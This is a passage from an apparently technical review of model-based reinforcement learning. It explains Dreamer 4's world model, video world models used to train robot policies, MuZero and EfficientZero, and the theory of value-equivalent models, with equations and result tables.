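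The problem had gone unseen because the imagined games looked consistent when the original policies played inside their own models. When Lu and colleagues let an independent policy play in those models, balls disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off the paddle. For Dreamer 3, they added a loss on the image region around the ball. With a policy that learned directly from the generated images, this raised the Pong score from −19.2 to −13.4, which is still poor.

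Their proposed explanation is that, while the agent trains, the model only has to be accurate near the current policy's behaviour, and new real data keep correcting it as the policy changes. To check this, they froze the models at various points while the policies went on learning. Dreamer 3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected. Of the other three agents, one did not get worse, and the results for the other two were weaker or inconsistent.

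Dreamer 3 is partly protected against model error because it keeps collecting real data. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, lacks this protection because it learned from a fixed dataset how to obtain diamonds.

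## The case for larger world models: Dreamer 4 and robot policies trained in video models

Dreamer 4 collects no new data while its policy trains, so its world model has to be accurate beforehand. The claim is that a large enough network, trained on enough recorded experience, can become accurate enough to train a policy that has never acted in the real environment. Training this way would be most useful for robots, because a half-trained robot can break things and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt.

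Hafner and colleagues released Dreamer 4 in September 2025. They consider Dreamer 3's recurrent network fast but hard to scale to varied data, so they replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models. The new world model has 2 billion parameters, five times as many as the largest Dreamer 3 in their earlier tests. They trained it on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, whereas a Dreamer 3 run in Minecraft needed one GPU.

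### Predicting a frame in four passes

The first part of the model, the tokenizer, compresses each video frame. It turns a Minecraft frame of 640 by 360 pixels, which has 691,200 colour values, into 256 vectors of 32 numbers, or 8,192 numbers in all. It learns by reconstructing the original frame while a random share of the image, up to 90 per cent, is hidden. The team found that hiding parts of the image made the videos generated later more spatially consistent.

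The second part, the dynamics transformer, takes the compressed frames and the actions so far and predicts the next compressed frame. It generates each frame by diffusion, which means starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Let $x_0$ be the noise, $x_1$ the clean compressed frame and $\tau$ the signal level, which runs from 0 to 1. A partly cleaned frame is

$$x_\tau=(1-\tau)\,x_0+\tau\,x_1$$

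In the usual training scheme, the network takes $x_\tau$ as input and predicts the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$, which points from the noise to the clean frame. To generate a frame in $K$ steps, the program starts from noise and adds $1/K$ of the predicted velocity at each step.

At first the input is nearly all noise, so the network can predict only an average over many possible frames. The best direction for each step changes as the frame becomes clearer, so taking only a few large steps produces an inaccurate frame. Typical diffusion models take 64 steps or more, each requiring a full pass through the network, which is too slow for a policy that needs very many imagined frames.

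A shortcut model also receives the step size as an input. For the smallest steps, it learns from real frames in the usual way. For every larger step, it learns to match the result of two steps of half the size. If the two half steps have velocities of 1.0 and 2.0, the target for the full step is their average, 1.5. After this training, four steps come close to the quality of 64.

Shortcut forcing combines this idea with diffusion forcing, in which each frame of a training sequence has its own signal level. The model learns to predict the next frame from past frames that may be clean or noisy. This is useful in imagination, where the past frames are the model's own imperfect output.

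### Choices that limit drift

Hafner and colleagues trace part of the compounding error in generated video to the velocity target. The target contains the noise $x_0$, so the network must output fine random detail, and subtle errors in that detail can build up from frame to frame. They instead made the network predict the clean frame $x_1$ and measured its error on that frame. They also gave more weight to nearly clean inputs, because the network can learn little more than the average frame from pure noise.

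To compare versions, the researchers trained each one for 48 hours and generated 1,024 videos of 20 seconds. They scored these by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how far the statistics of generated videos are from those of real ones, so a lower score is better.

| Version (each adds one change to the row above) | Passes per frame | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion forcing | 64 | 306 |
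| Fewer passes | 4 | 875 |
| Shortcut training | 4 | 329 |
| Network predicts clean frames | 4 | 326 |
| Training error measured on clean frames | 4 | 151 |
| More weight on nearly clean inputs | 4 | 102 |

Predicting clean frames made almost no difference until the team also measured the error on them. Changes to the architecture and more detailed latents then lowered the distance to 57. The same final architecture scored 124 when it used velocities instead of clean frames. These scores compare chunks of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, so a video could score well even if a wall vanished between chunks.

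During generation, the program also mixes a little noise into the past frames, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in them. (The paper gives their signal level as 0.1, which by its own definition would be nearly pure noise. It presumably means 10 per cent noise.)

### From recorded play to a policy

Dreamer 4 trains in three phases:

1. The tokenizer, and then the dynamics transformer, learn from all the recorded video.
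2. The team adds a policy head and a reward head, which are small networks that read the transformer's output for a given task. The policy head learns to imitate the human players, which is called behavioural cloning. The reward head learns to recognise when a task is complete. There are 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe.
3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts that start from recorded clips. The transformer stays frozen, and only the policy head and a new value head change. The value head learns from λ-returns, as in earlier versions.

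In the second phase, half of the training clips show a player completing one of the tasks, and the other half are a random sample of everything recorded. The policy imitates only the successful clips, while the dynamics transformer trains only on the random ones. If the transformer trained on the successful clips too, attempts would succeed far more often in its training data than they really do. It might then predict success after almost any action, and the policy could not learn which actions matter.

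Hafner and colleagues took a second precaution against such optimism. The policy and reward heads receive the name of the task, but the part of the transformer that predicts frames does not. The task can therefore affect the predicted frames only through the policy's actions, so naming a diamond as the goal does not by itself make the model more likely to predict one.

### A policy loss that ignores the size of the advantage

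The advantage of an imagined action is its λ-return minus the value head's estimate for that state. Earlier versions of Dreamer used its size. Dreamer 4 uses a method called PMPO, which keeps only the sign. It sorts the $N$ imagined states of a batch into a set $D^+$, where the advantage is zero or more, and a set $D^-$, where it is negative, and minimises

$$-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{N}\sum\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{clone}}\big]$$

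with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$. The first term makes the actions in $D^+$ more likely, and the second makes those in $D^-$ less likely. Each set has half the weight, whatever its size. If only 50 of 1,000 imagined actions did better than expected, each of them counts 19 times as much as one of the other 950. Tasks with large and small returns also get equal attention, so this version needs no rescaling of returns.

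Ignoring the size also limits the harm from a very wrong prediction, although a prediction that reverses the sign still does damage. In the corridor, the false value of 6.0 would push the policy to the right because it exceeds the 4.5 for going left, and a false value of 600 would have the same effect.

The third term penalises the policy for departing from $\pi_{\text{clone}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from the second phase. The penalty is largest for actions that the human players almost never took. Before weighting, it is 4.6 nats for always choosing an action to which the clone gives a 1 per cent chance, and 0.7 nats for always choosing one with a 50 per cent chance. The policy therefore tends to stay near the recorded behaviour, where the world model has data, but the penalty also makes it harder for the policy to learn something no player did.

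### Diamonds from recorded play

The data came from OpenAI's VPT project, which had paid people to play Minecraft and recorded 2,541 hours of video with their mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. Every episode began in a random world with an empty inventory, and the agents had to craft items through the game's menus as people do.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
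|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, pretrained or fine-tuned | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from scratch, no task input | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model, no task input | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Cloning from scratch, with task input | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning from Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 before imagination training | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

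The last two rows isolate the effect of imagination training, which raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe by 12 percentage points and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It made little difference to the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained in nearly every episode. Starting the cloned policy from the pretrained world model instead of from scratch had a larger effect, raising the iron pickaxe success rate from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent. Much of Dreamer 4's lead over the other agents therefore comes from what the network learned by predicting video rather than from practice in imagination.

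The diamond figure is based on seven episodes in which the agent found diamonds. If imagination training had made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would come after it would have been less than 1 per cent, so the improvement is probably real, but the rate is uncertain. The agent also didn't have to work out the order of the steps, because it was given a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining logs to mining diamonds.

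VPT's cloned agents learned from 270,000 hours of web video, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 used. A later version of VPT found diamonds, but only after 194,000 hours of practice in the game itself. Dreamer 3 needed 1,400 hours of practice in the game, with simplified crafting.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that new policies trained in frozen Dreamer 3 models usually played worse than the originals. Those policies started from scratch, while Dreamer 4's policy starts as a competent imitation of human players and is penalized for straying from it. The Minecraft result is good evidence that a large model can improve such a policy without real interaction, but it doesn't establish whether the model could train one from scratch.

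### Playing inside the model

FVD measures how realistic a video looks, but a policy needs the world model to respond correctly to its actions. Hafner and colleagues tested this by having a person use a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside the world model, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. The person completed 14. The same test in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, yielded 5 completed tasks with the large version and none with the small one. After the player placed a few blocks, the large version tended to generate a whole structure that the player had not built.

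Dreamer 4 ran at 21 frames a second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game. Its context covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, compared with at most 1.6 seconds for the earlier models tested. Anything out of sight for more than 9.6 seconds can be different when it comes back into view. Inventory items were also sometimes unclear or changed over time. These errors could matter a great deal for crafting, which depends on exactly what the player is carrying.

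A person playing normally is also a gentler test than reinforcement learning. The person has no reason to exploit the model's mistakes.

The best argument for scaling this approach further may be that it needs few action labels, since most video on the internet comes with no record of anyone's actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 of them. The model still gained 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of image accuracy, and all of it by another. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model gained about three quarters of that benefit in two other regions of the game, which look very different. Both tests covered only 16-frame predictions.

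### False successes in robot video models

Hafner and colleagues also trained the Dreamer 4 world model on 180 hours of robot video. People could steer an imagined robot inside the model to pick up objects or flip a bowl. This tested only the world model, but in 2026 several groups trained robot policies in other video models.

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. They first learn by imitating human demonstrations. A video generator, adapted to take robot actions as input, then serves as the world model for reinforcement learning. A common learning rule is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs several rollouts from the same start and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. GRPO has no critic to estimate future rewards, so if the reward comes only at the end of the task,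 the world model has to predict the whole attempt correctly. That can take more than 200 frames, compared with about 15 steps in Dreamer 3.

In this setting the most harmful error is a false success. Liu, Bai and colleagues (*World-VLA-Loop*, 2026) found that existing video models often showed a successful grasp when the gripper had narrowly missed. Robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so the models had seen few failures. To address this, the team pretrained their model on 35,000 simulated clips that included both successes and near misses, then collected about 50 of each for a new task. They also trained a reward head to tell success from failure jointly with the video generator, so that this training would shape the generated video too.

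They checked the model by replaying recorded actions in it and comparing the outcome with what had really happened. On the real-robot data, the generated video showed the right outcome in 90 per cent of cases. This fell to 80 per cent without the reward head and to 54 per cent, close to chance, without the near misses.

A later comparison links this kind of accuracy to better policies. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) trains the same starting policy, with the same budgets, in two video models: WorldSync, designed to follow actions more closely, and Ctrl-World, trained on expert demonstrations. On four real-robot tasks, the policies trained in WorldSync had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher. On two of the tasks, training in Ctrl-World brought no improvement or made the policy worse. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so the gaps are only three to six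 trials per task, but WorldSync was ahead on all four.

### Keeping the model accurate as the policy changes

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, that distribution shift is a problem here too, since a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop deals with this by running the new policy on the real robot after a round of reinforcement learning in the model, then adding the policy's successes and near misses to the data for refitting the model.

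Liu and colleagues tested two rounds of this on a robot arm, with 30 trials per figure:

| Task | Imitation only | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

In the first round, the policy exploited the model on the cube task by learning to move in front of the cube, a movement whose result the model mispredicted. After the team added real recordings of this behaviour to the data, the next model handled such cases better and the next policy pushed more precisely.

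Each round starts again from the imitation policy, so the second round's advantage can't come from training the policy for longer. The advantage suggests that the refitted model was better to train in. But the second round added only four successes in 30 on each task, which could be chance, although the total gain over both rounds is too large to be.

The WoVR system used the same remedy, refitting its model after an initial phase of policy training. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that relies more on keeping the policy's actions predictable. To explore, a policy adds noise to its actions. If the noise is independent at each moment, the robot arm jitters in ways that are rare in the model's training data, and the model's predictions get worse. WoVR+ instead draws one noise value for a whole chunk of consecutive actions, which shifts the movement without adding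 jitter. On a simulated task in which a robot adjusts a bottle, this raised success from 79 to 93 per cent, while independent noise left it at 77. On a second task, pressing a bell, the final scores were closer, at 92 and 89 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues also prepared the model for its own mistakes by blurring the area around the gripper in some of the past frames during training. This serves much the same purpose as the noise in Dreamer 4's context. They also kept the first real frame in the context throughout each rollout as a fixed reference for the scene.

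The real-robot test began with 100 demonstrations per task, followed by 120 attempts per task by the imitation policy. The world model was trained on these attempts. The policy then went through 50 updates in the model with no further robot data. In 20 trials on each of six tasks, its average success rate rose from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent, and it improved on every task. So a fixed model can be enough to improve a policy moderately, at least when the model has learned from the starting policy's own attempts, including the failed ones.

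*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a larger gain. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success over four real-robot tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. Success rose most on a task with a cup, from 33.3 to 83.3 per cent. These systems cannot be ranked by their gains because their tasks and starting policies differ.

### Longer robot tasks

Video models still lose accuracy over long rollouts. By around 300 frames, the picture in World-VLA-Loop became too blurred to judge success, so Liu and colleagues left out the longest simulated tasks. Zhou and colleagues studied a longer task, in which a robot packs a phone into a box in four stages over about 700 control steps. When they replayed recorded actions in the model from the beginning, objects drifted or disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages would succeed.

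Their solution resembles MBPO's branched rollouts. Each imagined rollout starts from a real recording of the moment when a stage begins, covers only that stage and earns a reward for completing it. They compared several versions on the real robot, with 20 trials of the complete task for each:

| Start of the imagined rollouts | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No imagination training | – | 30% |
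| Beginning of the task | Whole task | 50% |
| Beginning of the task | Each stage | 55% |
| One critical moment late in the task | Final stage | 50% |
| Start of a stage, in proportion to how often the policy reaches it | Each stage | 20% |
| Start of a stage, all four equally often | Each stage | 75% |

The best and worst versions used the same model and the same short rollouts, and differed only in how often the policy practised each stage. In the worst version, the policy completed the last stage in 4 of the 18 trials that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 in the best. Shorter rollouts reduced the model's errors and took less computation, but they helped the policy only when it practised the late stages often enough.

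### The cost of imagined video

Generating video takes a lot of computation. World-VLA-Loop's model takes about 6 seconds to produce a batch of 24-frame clips, and training a policy for one task takes 25 to 35 hours. *DreamFormer* (2026) reduces the computation by compressing the images from all of a robot's cameras into a single token per time step. It also learns its world model once, from recordings of a robot playing without any task or reward, and then learns each task entirely inside that model.

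An ordinary diffusion rollout has to finish one frame before the policy can choose an action and the next frame can begin. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) saves time by denoising several future frames at once. The policy picks provisional actions while the frames are still noisy and revises them as the frames become clearer.

Cohen and colleagues fix the random numbers used to sample each action for the whole process, so that an action usually changes only when the policy's probabilities do. If the program sampled each action afresh on every pass, the actions would keep changing even when the probabilities stayed the same, and each change would disturb all the later frames. Without the fixed random numbers, scores dropped substantially, and on two Atari games they collapsed.

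With this method, the policies performed as well as before using only 16 passes for 32 frames, where the standard method needs at least 32. Training on an Atari game took about 19 hours instead of 27. Like Dreamer 3, the agent keeps its model accurate by refitting it on new experience throughout training. The tests covered four Atari games and four 3D games but no robots, so they show that the method saves computation but don't show whether it helps real robots succeed more often.

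Cohen and colleagues also compared the generated videos with what had happened in the games. More passes generally made the videos look more realistic, but sometimes moved them further from the true sequence of events.

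## The case for predicting only rewards and values: MuZero

A video model has to predict the whole image, although a decision usually depends on very little of it. In Pong, an ordinary prediction loss penalizes errors in the shade of the background as well as errors in the position of the ball, so a network of limited size may use most of its capacity on detail that has no effect on reward. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, trains its model to predict only what the agent needs for a decision: the next reward, the value of the state and the action to take.

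Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) make this argument precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that fitting a model by maximum likelihood, the usual method, can produce wrong values even when another model of the same size would give exactly the right ones.

For example, suppose that a step leads to state A or state C with equal probability. A is worth 0, C is worth 10, and a third state, B, is worth 5. Ignoring discounting, the step is worth 5. Suppose also that the model is so simple that it must put 98 per cent of its probability on one state and 1 per cent on each of the others. Maximum likelihood training puts the 98 per cent on A or C, because B never occurs, and the model then values the step at 0.15 or 9.85. A model that puts the 98 per cent on B is wrong about where the step leads but values it at exactly 5.

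Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on two small grid problems. They fitted models of restricted size to data from random play, planned a policy in each model and ran it in the real environment. Models fitted to values did better than those fitted by maximum likelihood in every setting, and their advantage was largest for the smallest models.

### Three networks

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by searching ahead with the real rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a model made up of three networks:

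$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Representation:}\quad & s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)\\
\text{Dynamics:}\quad & r^k,\,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)\\
\text{Prediction:}\quad & p^k,\,v^k=f(s^k)
\end{aligned}$$

The representation network turns recent observations into a latent state $s^0$, where the superscript is the number of imagined steps. The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The prediction network outputs a policy $p$, which gives each action a probability, and a value $v$.

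In Atari, MuZero encodes the last 32 frames (884,736 colour values) and the last 32 actions as a latent state of 9,216 numbers. The latent state only has to produce the right rewards, values and policies. It need not contain enough information to redraw the screen, because MuZero has no decoder. A predicted latent state also doesn't have to match what the representation network would compute from the next real frame, unlike in Dreamer, where the predictor has to match the encoder's output.

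MuZero has to learn some of the rules of the game implicitly. It is given the legal moves in the current position, but not in the later positions it searches. For those, the network learns to assign a low probability to moves that never occur. A search can also run past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same value.

The dynamics network is deterministic, so the same state and action always produce the same next latent state. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work.

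### Searching in latent space

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The current latent state is the root of a tree, and each branch is an action that the agent might take. The search repeats three steps, which together make one simulation:

1. *Selection.* Start at the root and keep choosing the action with the highest score, until the path leaves the existing tree.
2. *Expansion.* Apply the dynamics network once to get a new latent state and its reward, then apply the prediction network to get its policy and value.
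3. *Backup.* Add up the discounted rewards along the path, let the new state's value stand in for everything after it, and update the average return of each action on the path.

The score of an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\bar Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the action's average return so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability that the policy network assigns to the action, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with the number of simulations. The first term favours actions with high average returns, and the second favours actions with high policy probability that the search has rarely tried.

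Suppose the search has tried left 15 times, with an average return of 0.6, and right once, with a return of 0.5. The policy network gives left a probability of 0.8 and right a probability of 0.2. Left scores $0.6+0.25=0.85$ and right scores $0.5+0.5=1.0$, so the next simulation goes right. If that simulation also returns 0.5, right's score falls to 0.84, left's rises to 0.86, and the search goes back to left.

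MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Its search policy $\pi$ is the share of visits that each action received at the root. If 40 of 50 simulations went left and the other 10 went right, $\pi$ gives left a probability of 0.8. Because visits accumulate on the actions that turned out well, $\pi$ is usually a better policy than the network's own. MuZero samples its move from $\pi$. In Atari, it sharpens this distribution as training progresses by squaring the visit counts and later raising them to the fourth power, which would increase the probability of left from 0.8 to 0.94 and then to 0.996.

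### Training the policy to match the search

For each training example, MuZero takes a real sequence from its replay buffer and encodes the first observation. It then runs the dynamics network for five steps with the actions that the agent really took, and compares the predictions with what followed. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\,\underbrace{\ell^r(u_{t+k},\,r_t^k)}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\ell^v(z_{t+k},\,v_t^k)}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\,p_t^k)}_{\text{policy}}\Big]$$

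The reward target $u$ is the reward that the agent received. The policy target $\pi$ is the search policy from that moment in the real game. In board games, the value target $z$ is the final result. In Atari, it is ten real rewards followed by the search's own estimate $\nu$ of the rest:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{9}u_{t+10}+\gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

All three networks learn together from this one loss.

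Dreamer's actor learns from free-running rollouts, in which it picks every action and the model supplies every reward. MuZero's policy network instead learns to imitate the action probabilities that the search produced from states the agent really reached. Model errors can still mislead the search, and so the policy, but the search starts again from a real observation at every move. In board games, the value targets are the real results. In Atari, they combine ten real rewards with the search's own value estimate, and depend mostly on that estimate. With a discount factor of 0.997, the ten rewards would make up only about 3 per cent of the target if every step earned the same reward.

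Dreamer's loss measures only one-step error, whereas MuZero's penalises errors that accumulate over five steps, because its fifth prediction builds on the model's own previous outputs.

Old games contain search policies from weaker versions of the networks. The MuZero Reanalyze variant searches stored positions again with the latest networks and uses the new policies in 80 per cent of its updates. It also cuts the number of real rewards in the value target from ten to five and draws 20 times as many training samples from each stored state. This lets the agent learn more from the same experience but requires more computation.

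### Board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network and no knowledge of the rules beyond the legal moves in the current position. Training took a lot of computation. For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and another 16 to train the networks.

MuZero set a record on 57 Atari games with both large and small amounts of data. Scores are scaled so that a human player's score is 100 per cent.

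| Agent | Frames per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games, but it scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. R2D2 scored about 2,000 points there. A model that learns only from rewards and values has almost nothing to learn from until the first reward arrives.

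How much search helped depended on the game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it still kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched using the game's actual rules. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations and declined slightly after that. Choosing actions from the policy network alone also worked well. The team suggested that search helped less in Atari because the model was probably less accurate there and because, by the end of training, the policy network had learned most of what search could add.

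In Atari, MuZero's search may matter more for producing training targets than for choosing moves. When the researchers replaced MuZero's loss with that of Q-learning, a model-free method, and kept the network the same size, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The full agent learned an effective policy even with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight of the game's actions.

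### EfficientZero: when rewards give too little signal

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that MuZero did poorly with only two hours of play per game. They traced this to three problems, changed one part of the agent to address each, and called the result EfficientZero.

- *Too little to learn from.* A reward is a single number and often zero, and early value estimates are noisy. EfficientZero adds a consistency loss, which pulls the predicted latent state towards the one that the representation network computes from the next real observation. This target has hundreds of dimensions or more.
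- *Rewards at uncertain times.* When a player in Pong has missed the ball, it is easy to predict the loss of a point but hard to predict the exact frame. A model that is one frame late is wrong twice, once in each frame. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps, which is right as long as the point falls within them.
- *Out-of-date returns.* The recorded rewards in a value target come from an older, weaker policy. EfficientZero uses fewer of them when the data are old and runs a new search to estimate the rest.

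EfficientZero reached a mean of 194 per cent of the human score and a median of 109, which made it the first agent to beat the human average with so little data. DQN, an early model-free agent, had a mean of 220 per cent and a median of 96, but it used 500 times as much experience. Dreamer 3 later scored lower than EfficientZero with the same amount of data, although EfficientZero had the advantage of restarting levels early.

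EfficientZero's consistency loss weakens the original argument for MuZero, because it makes the model predict more than rewards, values and policies. EfficientZero still doesn't reconstruct images, but when data are scarce it needs a more informative training target than those three, as Dreamer does.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to robots with continuous actions, where a search cannot list every option. At the root, the search samples some actions from the current policy and others from a flatter version of it, which gives unlikely actions a better chance of being considered. EfficientZero V2 also changes the value target to an average of the returns estimated in the simulations, so value learning relies more on the model and less on old rewards. The agent did better than Dreamer 3 on 50 of 66 tasks, with between 50,000 and 200,000 interactions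 per task.

Researchers have continued to build on MuZero's search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces MuZero's influence on research into offline learning, random environments and complex action spaces. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses the same selection formula to search in a single world model shared across many tasks. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) keeps the search but replaces the single latent vector with a set of slots for separate objects.

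### When a wrong model is good enough

MuZero's success raises the question of how wrong a model can be and still support good decisions. Grimm and colleagues answer it with the Bellman operator, which performs one step of the value calculation. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state,

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

where the policy chooses the action and the environment determines $r$ and $s'$. The same operator computed in the model is $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

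$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V$$

In the earlier example, the model that put 98 per cent on B was value equivalent for a function that gives A, B and C the values 0, 5 and 10. It would not be for a function that gives them 0, 0 and 10, because the step would be worth 5 in reality but only 0.1 in the model. Each policy or function added to the sets can rule out more models. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment remains.

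Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoid this collapse by testing the model only on real value functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

Many wrong models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. If the walls of the corridor had changing patterns that never affected reward, a model could mispredict them and still meet the condition. In a grid world of four rooms, one such model allowed diagonal moves that the real environment did not, but its errors cancelled out and every policy kept its correct value.

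Any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the real environment, provided that $\Pi$ contains all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. This is because there is always an optimal deterministic policy, and a model that gives the correct value for each deterministic policy also ranks them correctly. Leaving even one out of $\Pi$ can break the guarantee, because that policy might be the best one.

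Grimm and colleagues relate this condition to a simplified form of MuZero's loss, with squared errors and no policy term. Averaged over the states that the agent's policy $\pi$ visits, the loss satisfies

$$C\;\mathbb E\big[\ell^{\text{MuZero}}\big]\;\ge\;\big\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal T}^{K}_\pi v_\pi\big\|^2$$

for some constant $C$, under a mild smoothness assumption. The right-hand side starts from the true value function and applies the model's operator for $K$ steps. If nothing changes, the model values $\pi$ correctly. So driving MuZero's loss to zero would make the model proper value equivalent, but this result has two important gaps.

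The first gap is that it covers only the policy that collected the data, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the trained model is less accurate for policies unlike MuZero's own. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies with their value functions and training the model on those too, which raised MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games slightly but significantly.

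The second gap comes from a step in the proof that replaces the average of the squared errors with the square of the average error. The two differ by a variance, which does not disappear when outcomes are random. Even the true model then has a positive loss, and another model may have a smaller one.

### A wrong model that beats the true one

Jiang (2024) constructs such a case in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The game has two steps. Whatever the agent does first, it lands in state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. A third state, B, gives a reward of 1/2 for either action, but the agent never lands there. The data come from an agent that acts at random.

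Jiang simplifies MuZero's loss to its reward part. The model receives the actions from a recorded game and generates its own states, and the loss is the squared error of the predicted reward. Jiang compares the true model with a wrong model in which the first step always leads to B.

Suppose the recorded game went to A and the agent then went left, for a reward of 1. The true model draws its own state at random. Half the time it draws A and correctly predicts 1. The other half it draws C and predicts 0, for a squared error of 1, so its expected loss is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its squared error is always 1/4. The other recorded games give the same figures.

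| | True model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| First step leads to | A or C, equally often | B |
| Expected loss | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Value of acting at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Value of the best policy | 1 | 1/2 |

The best policy goes left in A and right in C, and always earns 1. The wrong model values it at only 1/2, because in B looking at the state before acting gains nothing. If the agent could instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.7 at the start, the wrong model would lead it to do so and earn 0.3 less than it could have. More data would not help, because the wrong model has the smaller loss even with unlimited data.

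The wrong model is accurate for one policy, the random one that collected the data, and the result of Grimm and colleagues covers only that policy. If the best policy had collected the data instead, every recorded action would have had a reward of 1, so a model could merge A and C into a single state that gives a reward of 1 for either action and have zero loss. That model would value the best policy correctly, but it would also value always going left at 1, when that policy's true average reward is 1/2.

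Jiang's second example shows that the loss can also fail in a deterministic world, because of how much data it needs. Suppose an episode has 30 steps and both actions always lead to the same next state. Only the last action affects the reward, with left giving 1 and right giving 0. The wrong model has a latent state that records every action so far. It predicts the same rewards as the true model, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right 30 times in a row.

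Random play produces that sequence about once in a billion episodes, so the chance that a million recorded episodes contain it is less than one in a thousand. If the sequence is missing, the two models have the same loss, yet a planner using the wrong model would go right every time and get no reward. The number of episodes needed to see the sequence doubles with every extra step.

The data contain both actions in every real state about equally often, so they are not poor in the usual sense. Maximum likelihood would rule out the wrong model almost immediately, because the model predicts different states after left and right, while in the data both actions lead to the same state. The multi-step reward loss doesn't compare predicted states with real ones, so it can rule out the error only if the data include the whole sequence of actions.

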